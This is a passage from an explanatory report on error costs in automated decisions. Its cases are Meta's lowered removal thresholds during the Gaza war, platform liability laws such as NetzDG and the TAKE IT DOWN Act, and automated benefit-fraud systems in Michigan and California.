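Some Meta employees objected at the time. One wrote on an internal forum that the company's words and actions seemed "completely opposed", since it had promised to apply its policies equally. The BBC's *How Facebook restricted news in Palestinian territories* cites leaked messages in which an engineer worried about "introducing a new bias into the system against Palestinian users". Meta confirmed the measure to the BBC and said a "spike in hateful content" from the Palestinian territories had made it necessary.

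According to the Journal's report, quoted by The Intercept, Meta admitted internally that it had not been using its Hebrew classifier on Instagram comments, because it had too little data for the classifier to work well. Changing the threshold in the emergency therefore could not have made that classifier catch more Hebrew abuse there.

### The Al-Shifa video

Meta also lowered thresholds for removing whole posts. The Oversight Board says this affected the policies on graphic violence, hate speech, incitement, and bullying and harassment. Meta told the Board that the changes applied to posts from Israel and Gaza in every language. The Board did not publish the new thresholds, and there is no reason to think they were the 40% and 25% reported for comments.

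In the second week of November 2023, a user posted a video on Instagram of the aftermath of a strike on or near Al-Shifa hospital in Gaza City. According to the Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital*, the video showed people lying injured or lifeless on the ground, including a child who appeared to be dead from a head wound. In the caption, the user tagged news and human rights organisations and said that the Israeli army had targeted the hospital. Meta's software removed the video under the company's rules on graphic violence, which ban showing internal organs outside a medical setting.

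The user appealed, and Meta rejected the appeal automatically because its classifiers showed "a high confidence level" that the video broke the rules. Nobody at Meta had looked at the video. After the Board selected the case, Meta said it could not tell whether any organs were visible, but that even if they were, the video should have stayed up behind a warning screen because the user had posted it to raise awareness. Meta restored it with a warning before the end of November.

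Checking a classifier's decision against classifier scores adds little or no new information and makes appeals useless for measuring mistakes. YouTube's 50% reversal rate was informative because people judged the appeals. If software rejects appeals whenever its score is high, a platform will record few reversals no matter how many mistakes it makes.

The Board said that the lower threshold may have contributed to the removal. But if the classifier was highly confident, its score may have been above the old threshold too, and the video would have come down anyway. In that case, the error occurred because the system could not take account of the caption and no human checked the decision, so raising the threshold again would not have prevented it.

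Meta did take one step to limit the damage from mistakes. When its software removed copies of videos that staff had added to a bank of violating files, Meta withheld the usual strikes so that people who shared the videos would not also lose their accounts. The Board thought this helped but was not enough, since it did not restore the information. The exemption, as Meta described it, also covered matches with the bank, whereas a classifier removed the Al-Shifa video.

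The case suggests that restoring a post does not always undo the harm of removing it. Few journalists could enter Gaza and internet access was unreliable, so videos from ordinary users were an important source of news. The Board argued that removing them could also withhold information that people nearby needed for their safety. A video restored weeks later would come too late to help them. Some footage may also be evidence of war crimes, and Meta told the Board that it keeps removed content for only a year.

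A war can therefore increase the harm from both wrong removals and missed violations. To justify lowering the removal threshold, Meta needed to show that the harm from missed violations had increased more. This was more plausible for footage celebrating the attack than for footage of a bombed hospital.

### Human Rights Watch's 1,050 cases

The largest published collection of such cases comes from Human Rights Watch, which asked the public in October 2023, in English, Arabic and Hebrew, for examples of online censorship of any viewpoint on Israel and Palestine. Its researchers reviewed 1,285 reports received by 28 November and kept 1,050 in which they judged that Instagram or Facebook had wrongly suppressed peaceful content. Of these, 1,049 involved support for Palestine and one involved support for Israel.

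Human Rights Watch warns that this split may not reflect the overall distribution of censorship. People who distrusted Meta, or followed organisations critical of Israel, may have been more likely to see the request and answer it. The collection shows that many people had a similar experience, but not what share of Palestinian or Israeli posts Meta wrongly removed. It also didn't cover harmful posts that Meta left up, so it can't show how many more would have stayed up without Meta's measures.

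The content came from more than 60 countries and was mostly in English. Meta said it had lowered its removal thresholds only for posts from Israel and Gaza, so those changes cannot explain most of the cases unless Meta applied them more widely than it said. The notices users received also suggest other causes. Meta most often cited its spam policy, including for comments such as "Ceasefire Now", and sometimes cited its nudity policy for pictures of fully clothed dead people. In hundreds of cases, Meta applied its policy on dangerous organisations to posts that merely mentioned Hamas. That policy required moderators to remove a post if its intention was unclear.

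That wording also favours removal, but it is a standing rule and would have remained in force after Meta restored its thresholds. Human Rights Watch blames both the policy and heavy use of automation, but its evidence is stronger on the lack of remedies than on the cause of the removals. In over 300 cases, users showed that they could not appeal, often because the button did not work or the option was missing. An emergency policy that relies on restoring posts later does very little for users who cannot appeal.

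Complaints to 7amleh, a Palestinian digital rights group, also rose. Columbia Journalism Review reported that the group received more than 1,400 after 7 October, compared with 1,100 in all of 2022. The war increased the number of posts and people's interest in reporting removals, so the rise in complaints doesn't measure a rise in the error rate.

### When a temporary measure is legitimate

In *Al-Shifa Hospital*, the Oversight Board accepted that a platform may sometimes put safety first in an emergency and restrict speech more than usual, if the restrictions are temporary and proportionate. But it did not accept that safety justified erring towards removal for graphic posts that condemned or raised awareness of possible war crimes. The Board also distinguished the situation in Gaza in November from the days after 7 October, when attackers were using social media to broadcast their own atrocities.

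The Oversight Board's companion case, *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel*, shows how quickly the balance can change. About a week after the attack, a Facebook user posted a video of a woman begging her kidnappers not to kill her, and urged people to watch it to understand what had happened. Meta's software matched the video with a banked file and removed it. The removal was correct under Meta's rules, which banned footage of the moment of such an attack even if the user condemned the attack.

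The Board agreed with Meta's initial ban. Hamas and Islamic Jihad were broadcasting videos of hostages, there were fears of filmed executions, and the footage could degrade the victims and encourage more violence. The Board also approved of Meta's decision to withhold strikes. But within that first week, hostages' families had begun sharing such videos to campaign for the hostages' release. The footage in this case was part of a campaign by the woman's family, so removing it could now harm the people the ban was meant to protect.

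Meta began to allow the videos behind a warning screen around 20 October, but only from accounts on a list that guaranteed extra human review. It was unsure whether it had enough reviewers to extend the exception to all accounts, and did not do so until 16 November. It announced the change on 5 December. The Board considered a gradual approach reasonable but thought Meta had moved too slowly. It also criticised the company for not making clear what the exception covered and what would end it.

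For graphic videos, the Board preferred a warning screen that let adults decide whether to watch. Like a spam folder, a warning screen reduces the harm of a wrong decision. Meta's automated systems did not appear to be set up to apply one when a caption condemned the violence. If Meta could have added that option, its software could have kept many legitimate videos available without showing them to people who didn't want to see them. But the Board objected to Meta also excluding videos with warning screens from recommendations to adults.

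Meta's lower thresholds were still in place on 11 December 2023, more than two months after the attack. The Board's decisions contained no formal recommendations, and Meta said it would give no further updates on the hostage and hospital cases, according to PBS's *Meta's Oversight Board reversed initial decisions to remove 2 videos*. A year later, Meta told the BBC it had reversed the policy changes it made at the start of the war, but did not say when.

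## Laws that penalise missed content

Meta chose its own removal thresholds during the war in Gaza. Legislators can also push a platform towards removal by making it pay for the illegal posts it leaves up.

Critics argue that such laws will lead a platform that minimises its own costs to remove lawful posts, because the laws fine platforms for missed content and attach little or no penalty to wrong removals. They also say that checking a post properly costs money and that the deadline leaves little time for it.

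Suppose someone asks a platform to take down an intimate photograph. If the platform ignores a valid request, it expects a 1% chance of a $53,088 fine, the maximum under a new American law, so a miss costs it about $531 on average (*M*). If a wrong removal costs it $1 in lost goodwill (*W*), the threshold for removal, *W*/(*W* + *M*), is 0.19%. The platform therefore saves money by removing the photograph even when there is only a one-in-500 chance that the request is valid.

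The platform also has no reason to check the photograph before removing it. Removal costs the platform at most $1, so a $5 check can never pay for itself. If half of all removal requests are invalid, checking pays only when a wrong removal costs the platform more than $10. The person who posted the photograph may lose far more, but the platform doesn't bear that loss.

All of these figures except the fine are invented, and the argument may not apply to a real law. Such a law might fine only repeated failures, or let a public authority decide what is illegal. Users might also sue over wrong removals, or checking might be cheap.

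### Four laws compared

| Law | Deadline | Maximum penalty for misses | Remedies for a wrongly removed post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany's NetzDG (2018) | 24 hours if obviously illegal, usually seven days otherwise | €50 million, for systematic failure | Notice with reasons, lawsuits and, from 2021, a request to reconsider |
| EU terrorist content regulation (2022) | One hour after an official order | 4% of worldwide turnover, for systematic or persistent failure | Complaint to the platform, court challenge to the order |
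| France's Avia law (2020, annulled) | 24 hours after a user's report, one hour after some official orders | €1.25 million per failure, plus a regulator's fines of up to €20 million or 4% of turnover | For official orders, a court challenge that would not delay removal |
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act (2026) | 48 hours after a valid request | $53,088 per violation | None in the Act |

The NetzDG, or Network Enforcement Act, applied to social networks with at least two million users in Germany and covered 21 kinds of criminal content, including incitement to hatred and defamation. As Echikson and Knodt (2018) explain in *Germany's NetzDG*, a platform that made an honest mistake about one post faced no liability. The formula therefore can't use the €50 million fine as the cost of a single miss. But a platform couldn't be sure how many mistakes the authorities would treat as systematic, so it may still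 have wanted a wide safety margin. EU rules have since replaced most of this law.

Under the EU terrorist content regulation, a public authority orders the removal, so the platform doesn't have to guess whether the post is illegal. The platform must keep removed posts for six months, so mistaken removals can be reversed. The critics' argument applies better to the regulation's requirement that platforms that have repeatedly hosted terrorist material take their own measures against it. Those measures must include safeguards for lawful posts, and the regulation exempts material published for journalism, research or education.

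Experience with the NetzDG gives reason to doubt that a one-hour deadline is feasible, although Echikson and Knodt, writing when the regulation was still a proposal, thought it suggested the opposite. By their own figures, nearly a quarter of the posts Facebook removed under the NetzDG in early 2018 took it longer than 24 hours, although it had 65 people handling fewer than 300 reported items a month.

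France's Constitutional Council struck down the Avia law's removal duties in June 2020, before they took effect. Platforms would have had 24 hours to decide, without help from a judge, whether a reported post was clearly illegal, and could have been punished for a first failure. The Council concluded that these rules could only encourage platforms to remove reported posts, whether or not the posts were clearly illegal. It also rejected a duty to remove content within one hour, because officials alone would have decided what was illegal and a platform could not have obtained a court ruling in time. The Council accepted the critics' reasoning about incentives, but it had no data on what platforms would have done.

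### The TAKE IT DOWN Act since May 2026

The TAKE IT DOWN Act comes closest to the critics' description. It covers intimate images shared without the subject's consent, whether real or AI-generated. President Trump signed it in May 2025, and the duty to remove images took effect on 19 May 2026. According to the FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026), platforms must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request, along with any identical copies they know of.

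The Act also protects platforms from lawsuits over images they remove in good faith, even if the images turn out to be lawful. It gives the person who posted the image no procedure for objecting, although a platform may offer its own appeal. Requesters must state a good-faith belief that the subject did not consent, but two days is seldom enough for a platform to verify this. A malicious request could therefore take down a performer's lawful work or a newsworthy photograph.

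Enforcement has begun. The FTC sent warning letters to a dozen websites within a day of the deadline, and Inside Privacy's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act's Notice and Removal Requirements Enter Into Effect* reports that the agency intends to enforce the law "vigorously". *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum*, from the National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), a campaign group that lobbied for the Act, describes the first seizures of website domains. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) invited people to complain if a platform had not acted after 48 hours.

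The FTC set up a website where people can report platforms that left images up or had no way to request removal, so the agency's complaint data will cover missed removals but not wrong ones. The agency also advised platforms to give each requester a report number and status updates, but offered no similar advice about people whose images are removed.

### What automated copyright notices show

Copyright law offers a longer record of how platforms respond to this kind of liability. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, an American platform is not liable for its users' infringements if it promptly removes material when a copyright owner complains. Without that protection, it could owe up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement. Users can contest a removal with a counter-notice.

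The most detailed study of the system is by Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016), in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*. They surveyed or interviewed nearly three dozen platforms and senders of notices. They also drew a random sample from more than 108 million removal requests made over six months, most of which asked Google to remove links from its search results. Law students checked the sampled requests by hand, and all the requests appeared to come from automated systems.

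Nearly 30% of the requests were of questionable validity. About one in 25 named material that didn't match the copyrighted work, which would amount to 4.5 million requests in the full set. Another 15% may not have identified the work or the material clearly enough. One in 14 raised a question of fair use, the American rule that permits some copying for purposes such as criticism. Some senders' software still targeted websites that had shut down.

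In a separate sample of requests to Google's image search, 70% raised serious questions. One person sent 53% of the requests, all of them probably invalid. If so, about 36% of the rest were also questionable, so that sender does not explain the whole problem. These requests came mostly from individuals and small businesses, not automated systems.

The results don't show that 30% of copyright removals are wrong, though people often read them that way. Urban and colleagues examined removal requests, and Google may have refused some of the bad ones. A questionable request can also turn out to be valid. The mismatches, about 4% of the main sample, are the firmest evidence of error.

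*Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection*, a hostile response to the study, objects that the sample consists mainly of notices to Google and so cannot represent all copyright notices. That objection to the numbers is fair. Google helped fund the study, but Urban and colleagues disclosed this and said that no funder had directed the research or reviewed it before publication.

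Their interviews show more directly how platforms respond to liability. Most of the platforms received few notices and still had people check them. Those that received huge numbers had automated the process, and some went further than the law required by filtering uploads or letting trusted copyright owners remove material directly. Platforms described counter-notices as impractical and said that users rarely sent them, so this legal remedy did little to penalise wrong removals. Platforms were most likely to stop checking when the number of notices made it expensive, which fits the critics' argument.

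### Did the NetzDG cause over-removal?

On 1 January 2018, the day the NetzDG took full effect, Twitter and Facebook removed a post about "Muslim hordes" by Beatrix von Storch, a far-right politician. Twitter then used its own rules, rather than the law, to suspend the satirical magazine *Titanic* for mocking the post. Opponents of the law took this as proof that they had been right, but according to Echikson and Knodt, the press reported no further doubtful removals under the law in the following months.

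Their report found little sign of over-removal. In the first half of 2018, Facebook removed 21.2% of the items that users reported under the law, YouTube 27.1% and Twitter 10.8%. A platform that deleted every reported item to avoid a fine would have had a much higher rate. The Counter Extremism Project, a group that wants platforms to remove more extremist material, supported the research, and Knodt worked for it. These ties affect how far to trust the report's interpretation more than its figures, which come from the platforms' own published reports.

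In *Evaluation des NetzDG*, commissioned by the German justice ministry, the law professor Martin Eifert (2020) called systematic over-removal "mere speculation" and thought it implausible, because platforms, campaign groups and the press had not reported any. The share of complaints that led to a removal had fallen slightly, from about 17.9% in early 2018 to 14.7% a year later. However, Eifert had no access to individual decisions, so he could not check whether any were correct. People also seldom hear about a wrong removal unless the user makes it public, as Eifert acknowledged, so a lack of reports is weak evidence.

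Liesching, Funke and colleagues (2021), in *Das NetzDG in der praktischen Anwendung*, objected that a claim is not speculation just because nobody has tested it. They found more indirect signs for over-removal than against it, but admitted that the data could not prove it. YouTube made over 92% of its removals within 24 hours in the second half of 2019, although it usually had seven days for content that was not obviously illegal. It told the researchers that it had acted quickly even in doubtful cases to avoid large fines. Facebook said it tried to avoid over-removal but could not rule it out.

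YouTube's account of its own motives is valuable evidence, but the company disliked the law and had a reason to blame it. It also told Liesching and colleagues that strict deadlines and heavy fines gave platforms a strong incentive to block almost all reported items. Yet YouTube left up about three-quarters of the items that users reported that half-year.

The table shows how YouTube handled reports under the law. The counts come from *Praktischer Regulierungseffekt des Netzwerkdurchsetzungsgesetzes* (2021), the German government's answer to questions from members of parliament.

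| Half-year | Items reported | Items removed | Removals based on the NetzDG, not YouTube's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2018 | 214,827 | 58,297 (27.1%) | 27.7% |
| July–December 2018 | 250,957 | 54,644 (21.8%) | 23.6% |
| January–June 2019 | 304,425 | 71,168 (23.4%) | 17.5% |
| July–December 2019 | 277,478 | 71,907 (25.9%) | 5.2% |
| January–June 2020 | 388,824 | 90,814 (23.4%) | 3.8% |
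| July–December 2020 | 323,792 | 73,477 (22.7%) | 2.5% |

YouTube removed roughly a quarter of reported items throughout, but based fewer and fewer of those removals on German law. Liesching and colleagues think platforms may have escaped the law by writing broad rules of their own and checking posts against those first. Eifert also found it plausible that the threat of fines led platforms to delete more under their own rules. If so, the law may have caused removals that the statistics did not count as legal ones, and these would have applied worldwide instead of only in Germany. But the steepest fall came after YouTube tightened its hate speech policy in June 2019 in response to pressure from many countries, and the table cannot show how much of the fall was due to the German law.

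The removal rate can't show whether platforms removed too much or too little either, because nobody knows what share of the reported items was illegal. If only 10% of the items reported to YouTube in late 2020 were illegal, more than half of what it removed was lawful. If 40% were illegal, it missed at least two-fifths of the illegal items. Heldt (2019), in *Reading between the lines and the numbers*, concluded that the platforms' reports were unsuitable as a basis for further laws of this kind.

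Two of the critics' assumptions fit Germany less well than they expected. Checking was manageable for Facebook, whose staff each had fewer than five reported items a month and asked outside lawyers about 54 of them. Twitter had a heavier load, with 50 people handling nearly 265,000 complaints in six months, or about 880 each per month, yet it removed the smallest share. This fits poorly with the theory that overworked platforms delete by default, though Twitter also had a tradition of protecting speech.

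Platforms could also face legal action for wrong removals. German users sued Facebook over deleted posts, and some won. In August 2018, a Munich court held that Facebook could not delete posts that were legal in Germany, but a Dresden court held that it could. Eifert argued that the NetzDG itself allowed fines for systematic over-removal. Other lawyers disagreed, and the ministry's guidelines on fines discussed only failures to remove.

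The evidence therefore rules out the prediction that platforms would delete nearly everything users reported, but not a smaller effect. The later study found that most deleted comments were lawful, but Tech Policy Press' *Most Comments Deleted From Social Media Platforms in Germany, France, and Sweden* lists fear of fines as only one of several possible causes, so the finding doesn't show how large the law's effect was. A proper test would have had lawyers assess the legality of a random sample of reported posts, both removed and left up, from before and after the law.

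### The case for making platforms pay

Supporters of these laws use the same formula to argue that fines correct an existing bias towards leaving too much content up. A person whose intimate photographs spread online may suffer for years, but without a law, the platform loses almost nothing by failing to remove them.

Before passing the NetzDG, Germany tried a voluntary agreement in which platforms promised the justice ministry to remove most illegal posts within 24 hours of a report. Jugendschutz.net, a youth protection body, tested each platform with 200 reported items. According to Echikson and Knodt, Facebook removed 39% of them, YouTube 90% and Twitter 1%. The justice minister, Heiko Maas, used these results to justify the law. Opponents questioned the test, and 200 items chosen by one organisation are not a random sample of illegal posts. Still, sampling error can't explain a gap between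 90% and 1%, which suggests some platforms could have done much more.

Groups representing likely victims wanted a stricter law. Germany's Lesbian and Gay Federation thought 24 hours was far too long to leave up an obviously illegal post. The Central Council of Jews wanted the law to cover smaller platforms too. Jugendschutz.net wanted platforms to block new copies of material they had already removed, a duty that parliament had dropped from the bill.

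Laws that rely on reports are weak against new copies. In a study of videos by the extremist group ISIS on YouTube, the Counter Extremism Project found that users had uploaded 91% of them more than once and that 24% stayed up for over two hours. After testing YouTube, Facebook and Instagram in February 2020, it concluded that removing content on notice was not enough. The TAKE IT DOWN Act partly addresses this problem by covering known identical copies, which victims would otherwise have to find and report themselves.

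FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that the Act would give the public "recourse against digital exploitation and extortion" (FTC, 2026). The case for penalising missed content far more heavily than wrong removals is especially strong for intimate images. Each hour online gives people more time to copy an image, whereas most wrongly removed images can go back up with little lasting damage. The case is weaker for insults and defamation, which the NetzDG put under similar deadlines. Whether a remark is defamatory may depend on facts that the platform doesn't know, and removing it may silence a political argument.

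Strong reasons to fine platforms for missed content do not justify leaving wrong removals unpenalised. Even if missing an intimate image is 100 times as bad as a wrong removal, a platform should still check a doubtful request when the check would prevent enough harm to be worthwhile. Legislators could keep the 48-hour deadline and let the person who posted the image object afterwards. This would do little harm to victims if the image stayed down during the review.

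### Putting a price on wrong removals

The EU has tried harder than the United States to protect lawful posts. Under its 2019 copyright directive, platforms are liable for infringing uploads unless they make their best efforts to license material and to block works that copyright owners have identified. Poland asked the EU Court of Justice to annul the blocking duty, arguing that it threatened free expression. In April 2022, the Court accepted that large platforms could comply only with automatic filters and that these restricted speech (Case C-401/19).

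The Court upheld the duty anyway, because the directive also protects lawful uploads, in stronger terms. Platforms must make their best efforts to block infringing works, but they must actually succeed in not blocking lawful ones. A filter that cannot adequately tell the two apart breaches this requirement. The law also cannot make a platform block an upload if someone would have to assess it independently to know whether it was illegal. A parody that reuses a film clip should therefore stay up while its status is in doubt.

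The ruling reserves automatic blocking for clear cases and leaves up content that needs human judgement, which is roughly the opposite of the rule that the critics fear. Taken literally, it requires filters never to block lawful content, which is impossible because every filter sometimes does. The Court did not say how many such mistakes are acceptable or what a platform should pay for each one, so the ruling limits the design of filters without setting how much weight wrong removals should carry relative to missed content.

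The Digital Services Act, which has applied to platforms generally since February 2024, relies on procedure instead. Platforms must give users a statement of reasons when they remove a post, including whether software made the decision. Users have at least six months to complain to the platform for free, and the platform may not decide complaints by software alone. They can also go to an independent dispute body certified by a national regulator. If the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees. Small companies are exempt from the complaint and dispute-body rules.

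In the first half of 2025, by the European Commission's count, dispute bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platform in 52% of the cases they closed. This doesn't mean that half of the platforms' removals were wrong:

- As with YouTube's appeals in 2020, the cases people bring are probably stronger than average, especially after a platform has already rejected their complaint.
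- Some bodies find for the user by default if the platform doesn't supply the disputed post. Such a result shows that the platform failed to cooperate, and says nothing about whether the removal was right.
- People can also dispute a refusal to remove something, so some of the overturned decisions were misses.
- Dispute bodies live on fees and compete for cases, which may give them a reason to favour the users who choose where to complain.

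Platforms may also concede clear mistakes before a body rules, which would lower the figure. The size of these effects is unknown, so the error rate among removals in general could be higher or lower than 52%. The figure still suggests that platforms' internal complaints procedures leave many mistakes uncorrected.

The number of disputes matters more for incentives. Even if every overturned decision was a wrong removal, only about 900 were overturned in six months, on platforms that remove millions of posts. If losing a dispute costs a platform €100, and one in 1,000 wrong removals leads to a dispute that the platform loses, the average cost of a wrong removal rises by 10 cents. If another 3% lead to a complaint to the platform, and each complaint takes €5 of an employee's time, that adds 15 cents. The total of 25 cents is far below the price of having a person check each post before removing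 it.

The Commission can fine a very large platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the Act, including its rules on complaints. In October 2025 it reached the preliminary view that Facebook and Instagram did not let users explain or support their appeals properly. But a platform could avoid a fine for that by improving its complaints procedure while making as many wrong removals as before. Users can also claim compensation for losses caused by a breach of the Act, but few would go to court over a single post.

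More directly, a regulator could have independent reviewers check a random sample of each platform's removals and charge the platform based on the share that were wrong. This would count people who never objected, whom a charge based on complaints would miss. The reviewers would also need to check a matching sample of posts left up, because otherwise platforms could lower the charge by removing less.

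## Benefit fraud systems and wrongly accused claimants

A benefits agency that wrongly stops a payment keeps the money, at least until the claimant proves the mistake, whereas a platform seldom gains from wrongly removing a post. If the agency judges its anti-fraud work by the money it saves, it will count some of these mistakes as successes.

Suppose an agency stops 1,000 claims worth £1,000 each, of which 600 are fraudulent and 400 legitimate. Of the legitimate claimants, 300 send in enough evidence to be paid. The other 100 never see the letter asking for evidence, can't find the documents or give up, so the agency closes their claims as ineligible. It reports savings of £700,000, although fraudsters would have received only £600,000. If it makes the form so long that 200 legitimate claimants drop out instead of 100, its reported savings rise to £800,000.

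This measure ignores the 300 people who went without money for a while, and it counts the losses of the other 100 as a gain. Elkan's reasonableness condition, that a wrong label should cost more than a right one, fails for those 100 because the agency saves money on its books by stopping their legitimate claims. The target does not restrain the agency, though courts, politicians and the cost of handling complaints may.

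### Michigan's automated fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency let a computer system, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), decide whether many people had claimed unemployment benefits fraudulently. The system cost $47 million, according to FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016). The state later acknowledged that no human had double-checked the computer's conclusions and that it had imposed large penalties automatically (Bridge Michigan, 2024).

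One serious fault was that the agency took the quarterly wages employers reported for each worker and spread them evenly across the weeks. A worker might earn $1,300 a week for five weeks, lose the job and claim benefits for the remaining eight weeks of the quarter. The employer would report $6,500, which averages $500 a week over 13 weeks, so the claimant would appear to have hidden $500 of earnings in each of the eight weeks without work.

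The US Department of Labor later disallowed this use of averages. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that the agency reversed 6,872 fraud findings in one batch of 14,454 cases and traced 72% of the reversals to averaging. Another 15% of the reversals came after the agency contacted the claimant and learned something new. Staff had played some part in all of these cases, but they were using the same bad rule, so their involvement did little to protect claimants from it.

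When Michigan found fraud, it could demand the overpaid benefits back and add a penalty of up to 400% of that amount. A claimant overpaid $1,000 by mistake might owe $1,000, but a fraud finding could raise the debt to $5,000 before interest. If the only harms were the wrongful $4,000 penalty and the $1,000 lost by missing a real fraud, then under the removal formula the agency should have found fraud only when it was at least 80% sure. Deterring other fraudsters would justify a somewhat lower threshold, and the distress of a false accusation would justify a higher one.

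The penalties went into a state fund, so a wrong finding could raise revenue. *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*, by SBAM, a small business association, cites a legislative estimate that the fund grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years. Michigan Public's *State review* reports that the fund held about $155 million by late 2016, and that legislators had just taken $10 million from it to help balance the state budget.

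The fund let the state's budget gain from penalties whether or not the findings behind them were right. Its growth doesn't prove that anyone at the agency wanted false findings. The agency later announced refunds of $20.8 million, far less than the fund's growth, so most of the money probably came from findings the state did not reverse or from cases outside the review.

Evidence about who set the system's aims is also indirect. Governor Rick Snyder's administration introduced MiDAS two years after he signed laws restricting eligibility for benefits. The share of unemployed people in Michigan who received benefits then fell from 40% to 27% by 2019. Steve Gray, who ran the agency from 2019, told Bridge Michigan that this low rate was "baked into the system". Gray knew the system well but was not neutral, because he had earlier helped expose the false findings as an advocate for claimants.

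### Why Michigan's error figures differ

The best-known figure, that 93% of the system's fraud findings were wrong, comes from the agency's first review, which covered only some of the cases. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reports that the system flagged 53,633 cases, and that the agency reviewed 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965. Applying the 93% to all 53,633 cases would give about 50,000 false findings, but the agency had not yet reviewed the rest.

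The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency finished reviewing the fraud determination cases in August 2017. The final totals come from its *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), except for the overall number of reversals, which SBAM reported.

| Cases | Number reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| First review, 2016 | 22,427 | 20,965 (93%) |
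| Final review: decided by computer | 40,195 | About 34,200 (85%) |
| Final review: referred to an investigator | 22,589 | About 9,900 (44%) |
| Final review: all cases | 62,784 | 43,928 (70%) |

The first review covered cases that the computer had decided alone, so they are probably all among the 40,195 in the second row. In that case, the agency reversed about 74% of the computer's other findings, compared with 85% overall. The agency counted more cases in the final review than the original 53,633 and did not explain the difference in its announcement. The review left out 4,955 cases that claimants had already taken through the appeals process.

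Investigators' findings were wrong in 44% of cases, much less often than the computer's. Some of the difference may come from the kinds of cases that investigators handled. The agency upheld nearly 19,000 findings in all, so the system caught real fraud. But the computer's own decisions included between five and six false findings for each one upheld.

A claimant could still owe money after the agency reversed a fraud finding. According to the agency, most of the people whose findings it reversed in its final review had received benefits they weren't entitled to, but without intending fraud. That qualification is fair, although the agency had a reason to make it. In the earlier batch, it had reversed cases based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which employers were often slow to do. Some of those reversals may therefore reflect missing evidence more than proof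 of innocence, but a 400% penalty requires proof of fraud, which the agency didn't have.

### Refunds and the settlement

In August 2015 the agency stopped issuing automatic fraud findings and left these decisions to trained staff, but it kept collecting the debts. In January 2017 a federal judge approved an agreement to halt collection until staff had reviewed each case and sent a new notice, according to the Associated Press (2017).

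After the first review, the agency was refunding $5.4 million to 2,571 people, about $2,100 each. It had reversed more than eight times that many fraud findings, but in many cases it had collected none of the penalty. A measure based on refunds would therefore miss most of the people it had accused, including those who had spent months or years with a large debt and a record of fraud.

Claimants also brought a class action, known as *Bauserman*, in 2015. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court limited it to people whose money the state had first taken on or after 9 March 2015, as Legal News reported. The state agreed to pay $20 million in 2022, and a court gave final approval in January 2024, more than eight years after the automatic findings ended. More than 3,000 people will share the money, according to Pitt Law's *Bauserman Class Action Settlement Granted Final Approval*, by the claimants'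 lawyers. Their payments will average less than $6,700 before legal fees. The agency's review had covered cases against nearly 50,000 people.

### California's frozen claims

California had much better reason to fear large-scale fraud. During the pandemic, criminals used stolen identities to claim unemployment benefits across the United States. *Improving California's Unemployment Insurance Program* (2022), by the Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises the state legislature on the budget, reports official estimates of $18.7 billion in suspected fraud on temporary federal benefits and $1.3 billion on the state's regular benefits. Those sums were about 13% of the $146 billion paid in federal benefits and 4% of the $35 billion paid in state benefits. The federal programme lacked basic safeguards that the state programme already used.

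In December 2020, California's Employment Development Department hired a consultant to search nearly 10 million claims for signs of fraud. The consultant flagged 1.1 million. The department then stopped payments on all of them without warning and told claimants to prove who they were through a new identity service. More than half of the flagged claims, about 600,000, turned out to be legitimate. Those claimants waited several weeks for their payments to resume.

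At least 55% of the freezes were therefore wrong. Some of the other 500,000 claims would also have been legitimate, made by people who failed to complete the check or had no reason to try. The department treated state claims as fraud if the claimant didn't confirm their identity when asked. The Legislative Analyst's Office noted that many people had already used up their benefits by then, and that others may have given up after failing to send in documents. It thought fraud on state benefits could be as low as $100 million, a thirteenth of the department's estimate.

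The fraud estimate thus partly counted people who did not pass the department's checks. If the department had made those checks harder, fraud would have appeared more common, which would have seemed to justify the harder checks.

Even so, the numbers alone don't show that the department was wrong to act on the flags. It froze at least 1.2 legitimate claims for each fraudulent one, so freezing flagged claims made sense if continuing to pay a fraudulent claim was somewhat worse than interrupting a legitimate one.

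The Legislative Analyst's Office thought the department should have given claimants 30 days to prove their identity before it stopped their money. This would have spared most of the 600,000, but it would have paid fraudsters for another month. At the average state benefit of about $330 a week, 500,000 fraudulent claims would have cost about $700 million over 30 days. That is an upper limit, since many of the claims were probably legitimate or no longer being paid, but it is large enough to make the department's haste understandable. A more careful approach might have been to freeze only the most suspicious claims and write to the other claimants first.

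California's State Auditor found that the department did not measure how well its fraud-detection tools worked. The department therefore could not tell which warning signs were reliable, or whether a flag meant a 10% or a 90% chance of fraud, and had no sound basis for matching its response to the risk.

The freeze was part of a longer pattern. During the pandemic the department disqualified 3.4 million claims because claimants had not answered its requests for information, almost always about their identity. Meanwhile, each field office had an estimated 450 pounds of unopened post, and fewer than 1% of callers reached a member of staff. About 200,000 of the disqualified claimants appealed, and 78% of them won, although those who appealed probably had stronger cases than those who did not.

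The legislature had asked for weekly reports on how many people the department found ineligible. The department reported only 705,000 because it left out people it had disqualified on procedural grounds. Its reports therefore omitted most of the group likely to contain wrong decisions.

The Legislative Analyst's Office blames the department's poor treatment of eligible claimants on the way the programme works. Employers pay for benefits through a tax that rises when their former workers claim, and the department treated employers as partners and customers. The federal government, which pays the running costs, pressed the state to avoid overpayments. The benefits fund was also too small to survive a recession, which made lower spending attractive. None of these pressures was unreasonable, but all favoured refusing claims. The office estimated that improper denials cost eligible workers between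 $500 million and $1 billion in a normal year, while fraud probably affected fewer than 1% of state claims.

The office proposed that the State Auditor and appeals judges check a random sample of denials.

### Child Benefit and British travel records

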